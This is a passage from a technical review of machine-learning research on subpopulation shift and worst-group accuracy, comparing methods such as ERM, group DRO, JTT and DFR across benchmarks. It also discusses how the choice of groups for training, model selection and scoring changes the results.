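Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways in which groups can differ between training and test. In a spurious correlation, the attribute is correlated with the label in training but not at test. Attribute imbalance means some attribute values are much rarer than others in training, as negation is in MultiNLI. Class imbalance means some labels are much rarer than others in training. In attribute generalization, the test set contains attribute values that the training set lacks, at least for some classes.

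They measure the strength of a spurious correlation by the normalized mutual information between the attribute $A$ and the label $Y$, and class imbalance by normalized entropy:

$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{H(Y)}{\log K}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy (uncertainty) of a variable, $I$ is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label, and $K$ is the number of classes. Normalized mutual information runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Normalized entropy is 1 when all classes are the same size and falls as they become more unequal. The same formula with $A$ in place of $Y$ measures attribute imbalance. For attribute generalization, they only check whether the test set has groups missing from training.

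In the Waterbirds training set, the type of bird has an entropy of 0.78 bits and the background 0.82 bits, and the two share 0.54 bits, which gives a normalized value of 0.67. (Anyone checking this against the paper's tables should know that they give the mutual information as 0.37, which is the same quantity in nats, but the entropies in bits.)

| Dataset | Normalized mutual information | Normalized entropy, attribute | Normalized entropy, class | Types of shift listed |
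|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.78 | Spurious correlation, both imbalances |
| CelebA | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.61 | Spurious correlation, class imbalance |
| CXRMultisite | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.12 | Spurious correlation, both imbalances |
| MetaShift | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Spurious correlation |
| CheXpert | under 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.47 | Both imbalances |
| MIMICNotes | under 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.45 | Class imbalance |
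| MultiNLI | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.99 | Attribute imbalance |
| Living17 | no attribute | no attribute | 1 | Attribute generalization |

In MIMICNotes, a model uses a patient's clinical notes to predict death, and gender is the attribute. Living17 has 17 classes of living things, and its test set contains subclasses absent from training.

These numbers describe the annotations, not the inputs. Yang and colleagues note that a model can't exploit a correlation with an attribute it can't easily detect, but they expect most attributes here, such as backgrounds and words, to be easy to detect.

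### Gains by type of shift

The main results come from the hardest setting, where the methods have no attribute annotations for training or validation. The table gives worst-group accuracy for six of the 17 methods that can run in this setting. Class resampling is ordinary training on data with an equal number of examples from each class.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift | MIMICNotes | MultiNLI | Living17 | Mean of all 12 |
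|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 82.1% | 80.4% | 66.4% | 27.7% | 59.9% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.4% | 82.6% | 83.8% | 65.1% | 28.3% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 68.3% | 74.7% | 83.1% | 83.7% | 64.1% | 31.1% | 64.5% |
| Class resampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 81.0% | 82.6% | 66.8% | 31.4% | 64.3% |
| Classifier retraining | 76.3% | 69.6% | 74.6% | 83.1% | 83.4% | 65.4% | 31.1% | 66.1% |
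| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.2% | 63.8% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods improve on ERM for spurious correlations and class imbalance, but make little difference for attribute imbalance and none for unseen attributes. DFR has the highest mean, 6.3 points above ERM, but it does worse than ERM on six of the 12 datasets, and CheXpert contributes 2.8 of those points. Classifier retraining has nearly the same mean and beats ERM on nine datasets.

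The evidence about spurious correlations is less clear than the conclusion suggests, because most of the datasets combine several types of shift. On the six that have only one type, the best of the 16 other methods beats ERM by 3.0 points on MetaShift (spurious correlation); 3.6 on MIMICNotes (class imbalance); 0.4 on MultiNLI and 0.1 on MIMIC-CXR (attribute imbalance); and 1.4 on ImageNet backgrounds and 5.4 on Living17 (unseen attributes). All the gains above ten points are on Waterbirds, CelebA, CheXpert and CXRMultisite, where the classes are also unbalanced.

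On CelebA, plain class resampling beats every other method, so correcting the class imbalance may account for most of the progress there. On Waterbirds, class resampling adds less than a point, and DFR's 20-point gain probably comes more from the minority images in its validation set than from class balancing.

The 5.4-point gain on Living17 is weak evidence against the claim about unseen attributes. The test set has 1,700 images, or about 100 per class, so each worst-class score has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The gain also comes from the best of 16 results.

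Yang and colleagues also tested which part of the network needs balanced data. They trained the feature extractor (all layers before the last) either normally or with balanced data, and did the same for the final classifier. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training.

| Part trained with balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attributes |
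|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Final classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

This supports Kirichenko and colleagues' view that ERM already learns the core features, but only for spurious correlation and class imbalance. Under attribute imbalance, replacing the final layer doesn't help, and the features themselves have to improve.

### What happens to a method without attributes

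In its three annotation settings, SubpopBench gives methods attributes for both training and validation data, for validation data only, or for neither. When a group-based method has no attributes, the benchmark uses classes as the groups. Group DRO then minimizes the loss on the worst class, and group reweighting becomes class reweighting.

Without attributes, one method can turn into another. Mixup trains on blends of randomly chosen pairs of examples. LISA also blends pairs but uses attributes to choose them, and when it has no attributes, its scores match Mixup's on all 12 datasets, down to the standard deviations. Similarly, class reweighting does nothing when all classes are the same size. On Living17 and ImageNet backgrounds, three reweighting methods score exactly the same as ERM. A table listing 17 methods may therefore compare fewer than 17 distinct ones.

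The scores on Waterbirds show how much each method gains from attributes:

| Method | No attributes | Attributes in training and validation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| Mixup | 77.5% | 78.2% |
| LISA | 77.5% | 88.7% |
| Reweighting | 71.9% | 86.9% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 78.6% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 91.0% |

The right-hand column has an unfair advantage, because Yang and colleagues selected those models by worst-group accuracy on the test set. The advantage seems small, though, since ERM, JTT and Mixup don't use attributes in training and gain less than a point. Most of the 15 points that reweighting gains must therefore come from the attributes.

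Later papers handle the settings differently. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's stopping point by worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without attribute annotations. This treats the methods equally but doesn't show how well they would perform without them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts its eight baselines into three tiers by the annotations they need, but it reran baselines only on datasets that lacked published scores, so its other comparisons mix protocols from several papers.

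### Choosing when to stop training

Worst-group accuracy can rise and fall during training, so a researcher needs a rule for when to stop. Yang and colleagues tested 14 such rules, none of which uses attributes. The table gives the loss, in points, relative to an oracle that stops training when worst-group test accuracy is highest.

| Stop at | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift | NICO++ | Mean of six datasets | Mean of all 12 |
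|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Highest balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 7.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Smallest gap between class accuracies | 6.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 27.2 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Highest average accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 15.0 | 10.2 |

On the six representative datasets in the paper's main text, selecting models by average accuracy loses 15.0 points, while selecting them by worst-class accuracy loses 1.8. The difference is smaller over all 12 datasets but still large. A developer who can't afford attribute annotations should not select models by average accuracy.

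Much of the worst-class rule's benefit seems to come from class imbalance, however. About 90% of the patients in CheXpert have the same label, so a model can reach a high average accuracy by favouring that label, but its accuracy on the other class will be low. In MetaShift, where the classes are nearly equal, the two rules differ by only 0.4 points, even though the dataset has a spurious correlation.

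Choosing the model with the smallest performance gap between classes works well when there are two classes but fails badly on NICO++, which has 60, because a model that performs equally badly on every class has no gap.

### Worst-group accuracy and precision

When the groups are combinations of label and attribute, worst-group accuracy measures recall, the share of a group's examples that the model labels correctly. It doesn't measure precision, the share of the model's predictions of a class that are right. Yang and colleagues plotted worst-group accuracy against worst-case precision, the lowest precision over the classes, for many models on representative datasets. They found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, and they describe this as a fundamental trade-off.

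A change of threshold can produce it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a doctor uses the same classifier with two thresholds.

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Healthy patients wrongly flagged | 45 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
| Worst-class accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| Precision for illness | 53% | 31% |

The lenient threshold raises worst-class accuracy by 30 points, but more than two thirds of the patients it flags are healthy. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a false alarm does, which worst-group accuracy doesn't measure.

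A model with better features can improve both worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision, so the trade-off between them isn't inevitable. On Waterbirds with attributes available, the two measures have a correlation of about +0.79 across the average scores of 19 methods. ERM scores lowest on both, with 69.1% worst-group accuracy and 60.7% worst-case precision. But a different method leads on each measure. DFR has the highest worst-group accuracy (91.0%), with a worst-case precision of 77.5%. MMD, which tries to make features look alike across groups, has the highest worst-case precision (83.1%), with a worst-group accuracy of 83.9%.

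Yang and colleagues count calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, as part of the same trade-off because it is also negatively correlated with worst-group accuracy. But lower calibration error is better, so a negative correlation would mean that more robust models are also better calibrated.

### Slower shortcuts and more groups

Waterbirds and CelebA each have two classes and four groups, and networks learn their spurious features early in training. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) studied harder cases with the SpuCo benchmark. They trained over 5,000 models to compare ERM and eight mitigation methods on five datasets. As in SubpopBench, they tried 16 hyperparameter combinations per method, but they always selected models by worst-group accuracy on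 annotated validation data.

One of their datasets, SpuCoSun, tests whether it matters how fast a network learns the shortcut. The task is to classify a scene as recreational, residential, cultural or infrastructure. The spurious feature is a generated object in each image. In 98.5% of the training images of recreational scenes, for example, the object is sports equipment. The dataset has two versions, which differ only in how much the objects vary. In the fast version, the sports equipment is always a golf ball. In the slow version, it may be a golf ball, a tennis ball or a basketball, so the network takes longer to learn the shortcut.

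| Method | Use of attributes | Slow version | Fast version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Selection only | 29.3% | 21.9% |
| JTT | Selection only | 55.8% | 63.5% |
| SPARE | Selection only | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| EIIL | Selection only | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| DFR | Trains on annotated validation data | 67.3% | 68.2% |
| Group balancing | Training and selection | 69.9% | 64.4% |
| Group DRO | Training and selection | 65.5% | 64.7% |

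JTT, SPARE and EIIL infer the groups from an ERM model and then use them to train a second model. JTT uses the first model's mistakes, and SPARE clusters its outputs early in training. Both depend on the early model relying almost entirely on the shortcut. When the model learns the shortcut more slowly, it has already learned some core features by that point, so its mistakes and outputs no longer separate the groups well. Joshi and colleagues confirmed that the methods then misclassify more minority examples as majority ones. JTT loses 7.7 points and SPARE loses 4.1, but EIIL gains slightly.

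Datasets with more groups also had a wider gap between average and worst-group accuracy. Averaged over the eight mitigation methods, the gap was about 7 points on Waterbirds and 3 on CelebA. It was 13 on both datasets with eight groups, UrbanCars and SpuCoAnimals, and 15 on SpuCoSun, which has 16 groups. Sampling noise in the minimum explains some of this gap, but not most of it. SpuCoSun has about 250 test images per group, so if a model's true accuracy were 70% on every group, its lowest measured accuracy would be about 65%. As Joshi and colleagues point out, changing the number of groups or classes also changes other properties of the data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of groups.

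Simple group balancing beat group DRO on four of the five datasets, all but CelebA. This may be because group DRO concentrates on a few of the many minority groups. On SpuCoSun, it gave very different weights to minority groups of the same size. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compared discarding examples, repeating examples and weighting the loss as balancing methods for a small vision transformer. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the choice of method greatly affected worst-group accuracy for both ERM and DFR but barely changed average accuracy.

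Tuning had a large effect in SpuCo too. Within the recommended ranges, the worst hyperparameters reached at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy achieved with the best. On UrbanCars, Joshi and colleagues improved on earlier published results for the same methods by an average of 23% just by choosing hyperparameters carefully. Tuning takes about 100 times as much compute for methods that infer groups, because each setting requires inferring the groups and training another model. Joshi and colleagues suggest checking the inferred groups against annotated validation data, since their accuracy correlates with the final worst-group accuracy.

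Scores from SpuCo and SubpopBench aren't interchangeable. On Waterbirds, ERM gets 80.1% in SpuCo, which is higher than group DRO's 78.6% in SubpopBench. The selection rule can't explain the difference, since ERM scored only 69.1% in SubpopBench even when the model was selected on the test set. Some of SpuCo's authors also have a stake in the results, because they co-wrote the papers behind two of the eight methods, SPARE and PDE. One or the other of these has the highest worst-group accuracy on four of the five datasets.

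### When validation data are scarce too

In SpuCo's own datasets, every group has the same number of validation examples. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, instead tested mitigation methods with minority groups as rare in the validation data as in the training data. They made nine tasks from five image datasets, using four of the datasets in two versions. Each task has 800 training images and 200 validation images, except Follicles, a small medical dataset that they left unchanged. In the other tasks, a minority group has only eight training images and two validation images.

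They trained ResNet-18 networks with ERM from random weights, then tried to correct each network with five methods. DFR and group DRO were the baselines. The other three use techniques for explaining a network's decisions.

P-ClArC finds a direction $v$, of length 1, in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the spurious feature. It then replaces each representation $a$ by

$$h(a) = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z,$$

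where $z$ is the average representation of examples without the feature. All examples then have the same value along $v$, so the later layers can't use it. RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits each image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the edit changed the image's true class. If the edit changed only the spurious feature, the edited image goes into the training set with its original label, which adds examples to the minority groups. The teacher is meant to be a human expert, but Delzer and Bender used a second network.

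The table gives worst-group accuracy on four of the tasks. In the symmetric versions, the spurious feature matches the label in 98% of the images in each class. In the asymmetric versions, it is evenly split in one class and skewed in the other.

| Task | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, symmetric | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 37.3% | 50.3% | 4.8% |
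| CelebA hair colour, asymmetric | 40.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 55.8% | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| Camelyon17 tumours, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 75.6% | 60.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

Delzer and Bender conclude that CFKD is the most consistently effective method. It has the highest group-balanced accuracy on six of the nine tasks, but the highest worst-group accuracy on only four. CFKD comes from earlier work by Bender, and both authors worked on a later paper about it.

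CFKD had an advantage over the other methods in this comparison because Delzer and Bender trained its teacher on a balanced version of the data, while the other methods had only eight images for most minority groups. DFR was at a particular disadvantage because it retrained the last layer on reused training images, typically 32 of them, instead of the held-out data that Kirichenko and colleagues recommend. The network usually classified all of these images correctly already, so retraining had almost no error to correct.

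More generally, small validation groups make model selection unreliable. With two validation images in a group, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A model that is right on half of a minority group will get both images right a quarter of the time. If a researcher tries dozens of settings, some will probably score 100% on that group by luck.

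On the asymmetric CelebA task, P-ClArC did best on the validation data when it was applied near the start of the network, but its test accuracy was highest when it was applied at a middle layer. RR-ClArC had an even larger search space and was very sensitive to its settings. On the symmetric brightness task, its group-balanced accuracy was 79.6% with the true group labels and 86.8% with automatically generated labels that were almost identical. Group DRO gave steadier results, probably because it had fewer settings to tune, which left fewer chances to select one that did well on the validation data by luck. So although more tuning helped on UrbanCars, it can hurt when the validation set is this small.

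Automatic group labels are not yet a dependable alternative to annotation. Delzer and Bender generated group labels by clustering maps of the pixels that influenced each of a model's decisions. This worked well for background brightness but failed completely for gender in CelebA, where the clusters often followed background colour instead.

### How pretraining changes the comparison

Most of these comparisons fix one starting network, so their rankings might not hold for another. Yang and colleagues tested this by running ERM, JTT and DFR from 11 different starting points on three image datasets. These are some of the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds without attributes:

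| Network and pretraining data | ERM | JTT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K (1.2 million images) | 67.0% | 74.3% | 89.6% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-1K | 49.4% | 52.6% | 81.2% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet-21K (14 million images) | 69.9% | 73.8% | 88.9% |
| Vision transformer, SWAG (3.6 billion Instagram images) | 82.7% | 81.2% | 88.6% |
| Vision transformer, OpenAI's CLIP (400 million images with text) | 26.5% | 44.4% | 77.4% |

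DFR scores highest in every row, but its lead over ERM ranges from 6 to 51 points. JTT beats ERM in four rows and loses to it in the row with the most pretraining images. ERM starting from the SWAG network also beats JTT from every other starting point tested. More pretraining data isn't always better, since CLIP did worst here despite training on far more images than ImageNet-1K contains.

For text, the methods' ranking changes more. On CivilComments, again without attributes, JTT is best with BERT (69.6%, against 65.6% for ERM and 62.4% for DFR) but worst with RoBERTa, a later version of BERT with more pretraining. These comparisons are also unstable. In the main SubpopBench results, JTT with BERT scored 18.6 points lower (51.0%) on the same dataset in the same annotation setting, although the spread between seeds was only 4.2 points.

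The effect of a larger network can also depend on the method. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) compares two sizes of CLIP on Waterbirds. Moving from a ResNet-50 to the much larger ViT-L/14 raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 75.1% to 90.8%. But it lowered the score of a method that uses no training and matches each image to descriptions such as "a photo of a waterbird on land" from 46.4% to 25.4%.

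Some conclusions do hold across networks. Octadion and colleagues used four pretrained networks with worst-group accuracies from 20% to 95%, and the coverage of the prediction sets followed the same pattern with all four.

A network's pretraining data may also include images from the benchmark. SpuCoAnimals consists of ImageNet photographs, so Joshi and colleagues used a CLIP network for it instead of the usual one pretrained on ImageNet. That avoids one known overlap, but differences in results between their datasets then partly reflect the different starting networks.

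## Experiments that change the group definitions

Researchers use groups to train a model, to choose among trained models, and to score the chosen one. On Waterbirds, the same four combinations of bird and background usually serve all three purposes, but each purpose can use different groups. A hospital could train a model on groups defined by sex, use its accuracy in different age groups to decide when to stop training, and score it separately for each type of scanner. A grouping that works well for one purpose can be a poor choice for another.

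### Changing the groups used for scoring

Suppose two methods have the following (invented) accuracies on a test set with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background.

| Scoring group | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 90% | 82% |
| Landbird on water | 88% | 80% |
| Waterbird on land | 70% | 76% |
| Waterbird on water | 92% | 80% |
| **Worst of the four combinations** | 70% | 76% |
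| **Worst background** | 80% | 79% |
| **Worst type of bird** | 81% | 78% |

For the same set of predictions, method B scores six points higher than method A when each combination of bird type and background is a separate group. Method A scores one point higher when the groups are the two backgrounds, and three points higher when they are the two bird types.

A merged group's accuracy is the average of its parts, weighted by size, so merging groups can raise the worst-group score but never lower it. The score rises most for a method that fails badly in one part and does well in the rest. Here, merging by background averages 70% with 90% for method A, and 76% with 82% for method B. The four combinations are the right groups for detecting a background shortcut, because they show that method A loses 22 points on waterbirds when the background changes from water to land, while method B loses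 four.

Such reversals may be uncommon in practice. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) scored its models under several combinations of sensitive attributes, dividing continuous attributes at the median or at quartiles. The proposed method's worst-group performance generally stayed strong. This is reassuring about one method, but it doesn't show how often the ranking of many methods would change.

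Finer scoring groups can also become very small. *CIFA* (2026), which audits face-analysis models for weak combinations of attributes, found that weighting the loss by group raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on the UTKFace dataset from 65.91% to 74.19%. Those percentages match 29 correct answers out of 44 and 23 out of 31. If those are the group sizes, a different group was worst after the weighting, and each image in it accounted for more than three percentage points of the group's accuracy.

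### Changing the groups used for training

An accuracy gap between two groups doesn't show that those groups are the right ones to use in training. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Researchers couldn't close the gap by balancing the data by sex or by altering the parts of the X-rays that differ between the sexes. Later work found that chest drains and ECG wires, which the model used as signs of disease, appeared at different rates in men and women. When researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

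Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets. Each has a label, a spurious attribute and a second attribute, all with two values.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Second attribute | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Even or odd digit | Background colour | Digit colour | 60,000 |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex | 3,225 |
| CelebA | Blond hair | Perceived gender | Smiling | 12,500 |
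| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Mentions gender | Mentions religion | 8,900 |

In the training set, the spurious attribute matches the label in 95% of examples with one value of the second attribute and 80% of those with the other, or 87.5% overall. The test set contains all eight combinations of the label and the two attributes equally often, so the spurious attribute does not predict the label there. The second attribute is unrelated to the label in both sets.

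The experiments compared ERM with four mitigation methods: group DRO, resampling, domain-independent learning and CFair. Domain-independent learning gives each group its own final classifier on top of a shared network. CFair, short for conditional learning of fair representations, trains the network to represent examples with the same label similarly across groups. Group DRO and resampling can use groups that combine attributes with the label. Domain-independent learning and CFair need examples of both labels in each group, so their groups use only attributes.

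For each method, Alloula and colleagues varied the training groups and kept the test set and scoring groups fixed. They tried 15 groupings for group DRO and resampling and 12 for the other methods, with three random seeds. They report a total of 306 models, but these numbers would give 648 over four datasets, not counting ERM. Their main score was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

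ERM relied heavily on the spurious attribute. On MNIST, its accuracy fell from 94.3% on validation data resembling the training set to 69.8% on the unbiased test set. On CelebA, it fell from 95.4% to 86.5%. Its validation accuracy also differed by 2.9 to 11.6 points between the two values of the second attribute. A developer who noticed that gap might well decide to train on groups defined by the second attribute.

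Training on the second attribute alone lowered AUC in 10 of 16 experiments (four methods on four datasets). The paper reports no effect in four others and does not account for the other two. The largest loss was 0.14, for CFair on MNIST. By contrast, group DRO and resampling did well with groups that combined the label and the spurious attribute. Across all the groupings for these two methods, the best gains in AUC exceeded 0.07 and the largest loss was 0.08.

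The next table gives accuracy for the two values of the second attribute, averaged over group DRO, resampling and the four datasets.

| Groups used for training | Lower of the two accuracies | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Label and second attribute | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Spurious attribute | 69.6% | 7.4 points |
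| Label and spurious attribute | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Label and both attributes | 79.2% | 2.0 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |

Training groups defined by the label and the spurious attribute halved the gap, even though they ignored the second attribute. Groups that included the second attribute but not the spurious one didn't narrow the gap. Groups defined by all three variables had the smallest gap, so adding the second attribute can still help once the groups include the spurious one.

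There is only weak evidence that training on the second attribute widens the gap. The gaps have standard deviations of 2 to 4.5 points, so gaps of 7.2 and 6.4 points are indistinguishable. On the unbiased test set, ERM's gap was 19.4 points on MNIST and 5.2 on CheXpert, but less than one point on the other two datasets. The rise in the lower accuracy from 70.5% to 77.9% is much clearer.

Resampling by the second attribute couldn't have helped in this experiment, because each value already makes up half the training data and resampling leaves the proportions unchanged. The same is true of resampling by the label, by the spurious attribute, or by the label and second attribute together. Any harm from resampling on these groups must come from something else, such as chance or repeating some examples at the expense of others. Group DRO can change the weights, but even if it trained only on the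 half with the weaker correlation, the shortcut would still predict the label correctly 80% of the time.

Alloula and colleagues also tuned most hyperparameters for ERM and reused them for the other methods. Their group DRO models may therefore have been too weakly regularized, which could explain some of the performance losses relative to ERM.

### Distance from the unbiased distribution

Alloula and colleagues explain their results by how close each grouping can bring the training data to the unbiased test distribution. The table gives each combination's share of the training data before and after balancing the groups defined by label and spurious attribute. Each row covers two combinations, one per label, and its percentages are for a single combination rather than for the pair.

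| Half of the data | Spurious attribute | Original training data | After balancing | Unbiased test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% correlation | Matches the label | 23.75% | 13.57% | 12.5% |
| 95% correlation | Contradicts the label | 1.25% | 5.00% | 12.5% |
| 80% correlation | Matches the label | 20.00% | 11.43% | 12.5% |
| 80% correlation | Contradicts the label | 5.00% | 20.00% | 12.5% |

They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Let $U$ be the unbiased distribution, $P$ the training distribution and $p_j$ the share of combination $j$ in $P$. The divergence from the unbiased to the training distribution is

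$$D(U\,\|\,P) = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \frac{1}{8}\ln\frac{1/8}{p_j}.$$

Since each share in the table occurs twice, the original training data give

$$\frac{1}{4}\left[\ln\frac{12.5}{23.75} + \ln\frac{12.5}{1.25} + \ln\frac{12.5}{20} + \ln\frac{12.5}{5}\right] = 0.527.$$

The same calculation for the balanced data gives 0.113. Balancing all eight combinations brings the divergence to zero, while balancing by the second attribute leaves it at 0.527. (The paper prints the two distributions in the opposite order, which would give 0.344 before balancing and 0.098 after. The published figures of 0.527 and 0.113 require the order used here.)

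Balancing by label and spurious attribute doesn't fully remove the shortcut. The spurious attribute then matches the label half the time overall, but it matches in 73% of examples in the half that began with a 95% correlation and only 36% in the other half. A network that can detect the second attribute could still use the spurious one by predicting the matching label in the first half and the opposite label in the second. Alloula and colleagues instead attribute the remaining divergence to a new correlation between the label and the second attribute, but the proportions they report leave those two independent.

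Lower divergence strongly predicted higher AUC for group DRO and resampling, with correlations between -0.73 and -0.97 across datasets. But most groupings have a divergence of either 0.527 or about 0.113, so these correlations mainly show that the low-divergence cluster performs better than the high-divergence one. They don't establish that small differences in divergence matter.

The supporting theory also gives only a loose bound. Under its assumptions, the error on unbiased data is at most the training error plus $\sqrt{D/2}$. For the original training data, that term alone is 0.51, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate from guessing between two labels. Balancing reduces it to 0.24, which is encouraging, but a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error.

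The calculation assumes that training and test data differ only in the proportions of the eight combinations, and that the developer knows the test proportions. For group DRO, it also uses the best possible weights, which the algorithm may not reach. Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions rarely hold in practice. They found similar trends on MNIST when they weakened the overall correlation to 77.5% or reduced the dataset to 7,000 images, but neither change tests the assumptions about how training and test data differ.

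Group proportions alone can't explain every result. In a follow-up, *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on datasets of a fixed size, varying a chosen group's share from 0% to 100%. On the MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was about the same whether the fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. On skin images, a model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data included none from that source.

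Three common explanations failed to predict which groups would benefit from more data: the group's rarity in the initial training data, its low initial accuracy, and its class imbalance. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* proposes that balance matters when the network represents the groups differently. If two groups with the same label have nearly the same distribution of representations, any final layer will be about equally accurate on both, however the developer balances the data used to fit it. The proof covers only retraining the final layer, and the evidence for the wider claim is mostly correlational. Still, the hypothesis explains how the same rebalancing can have different effects on two datasets with identical proportions.

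### Noisy, finer and random training groups

Group annotations often contain errors. Alloula and colleagues took groups defined by label and spurious attribute and corrupted 1% to 50% of the group annotations, but kept the labels correct. Group DRO and resampling got worse once more than 10% of the annotations were wrong, but still beat ERM.

For resampling, this robustness follows from the arithmetic. Suppose a fraction $b$ of examples receive random group annotations, drawn in proportion to the original group sizes. After resampling, the data have the distribution

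$$P_b = (1-b)\,P_{\text{balanced}} + b\,P_{\text{train}}.$$

Examples that contradict the shortcut make up 12.5% of the original training data and 50% of the data when it is balanced using correct annotations. When half the annotations are randomized, they make up 31.25% of the balanced data. The formula gives a divergence of 0.189 at 50% noise, which matches the value in the paper.

Other annotation errors could make resampling less effective. Suppose 10% of the annotations are wrong and each error is equally likely to put an example in any of the three other groups. Because the groups that match the shortcut are much larger, their misplaced examples would make up a third of each rare group. Resampling would then raise the share of examples that contradict the shortcut to only about 34%, compared with 46% under the first kind of noise. Robustness to noise also depends on the method, since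 even low levels of noise reduced the performance of domain-independent learning.

Using finer training groups had no significant effect on group DRO or resampling in experiments by Alloula and colleagues. They randomly split each group in half, and on CivilComments they also replaced broad categories with more specific ones, such as mentions of Christianity instead of any religion. The random split should not affect resampling, because balancing the halves gives the same proportions as balancing the original groups.

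Training with completely random groups generally gave slightly worse results than ERM. Each random group has about the same mix of examples, so reweighting the groups can't weaken the shortcut. Marchenko and Somov instead randomly regrouped the test examples, which changed the score but not the models.

### Changing the groups used for selection

JTT doesn't use group annotations in training, but Alloula and colleagues found that its results depended on which groups they used to select the model. The table gives AUC on the unbiased test set.

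| Groups used for selection | MNIST | CheXpert | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, for comparison | 0.792 | 0.740 | 0.805 |
| None (average accuracy) | 0.925 | 0.734 | 0.786 |
| Second attribute | 0.890 | 0.791 | 0.786 |
| Label and spurious attribute | 0.925 | 0.791 | 0.831 |
| Label and both attributes | 0.922 | 0.682 | 0.831 |

On CelebA, every grouping gave between 0.943 and 0.948. The repeated scores suggest that different groupings often selected the same trained models.

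The CheXpert column shows that training and selection may need different groups. Grouping by all three variables gave the best average results when used for training, but the worst result on CheXpert when used for selection. Sampling noise is a likely reason, because the rarest of the eight combinations each make up 1.25% of the biased data, or about 40 of the dataset's 3,225 images, and the validation set contains only some of those. Selecting by the second attribute did as well as selecting by label and spurious attribute, even though the second attribute was a poor choice for training.

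In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied model selection when only some of the relevant groups are known. On CivilComments, they selected models using one known identity at a time, such as Black or Muslim, and measured worst-group accuracy over all the identities. They also gave only that identity to the methods that use group annotations in training.

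| Method | Black known | LGBTQ known | Muslim known |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 48.0% | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| Group DRO | 66.7% | 62.9% | 63.3% |
| DFR | 66.5% | 64.0% | 64.1% |
| JTT | 57.8% | 57.7% | 57.6% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 38.1% | 38.4% | 38.2% |

Group DRO and DFR improved greatly on ERM across all the identities, even when given only one of them. The model probably makes a similar error across identities, such as calling too few comments toxic, so a correction learned from one carries over to the rest. Automatic feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer with more weight on examples the first model handles badly, did worse than ERM.

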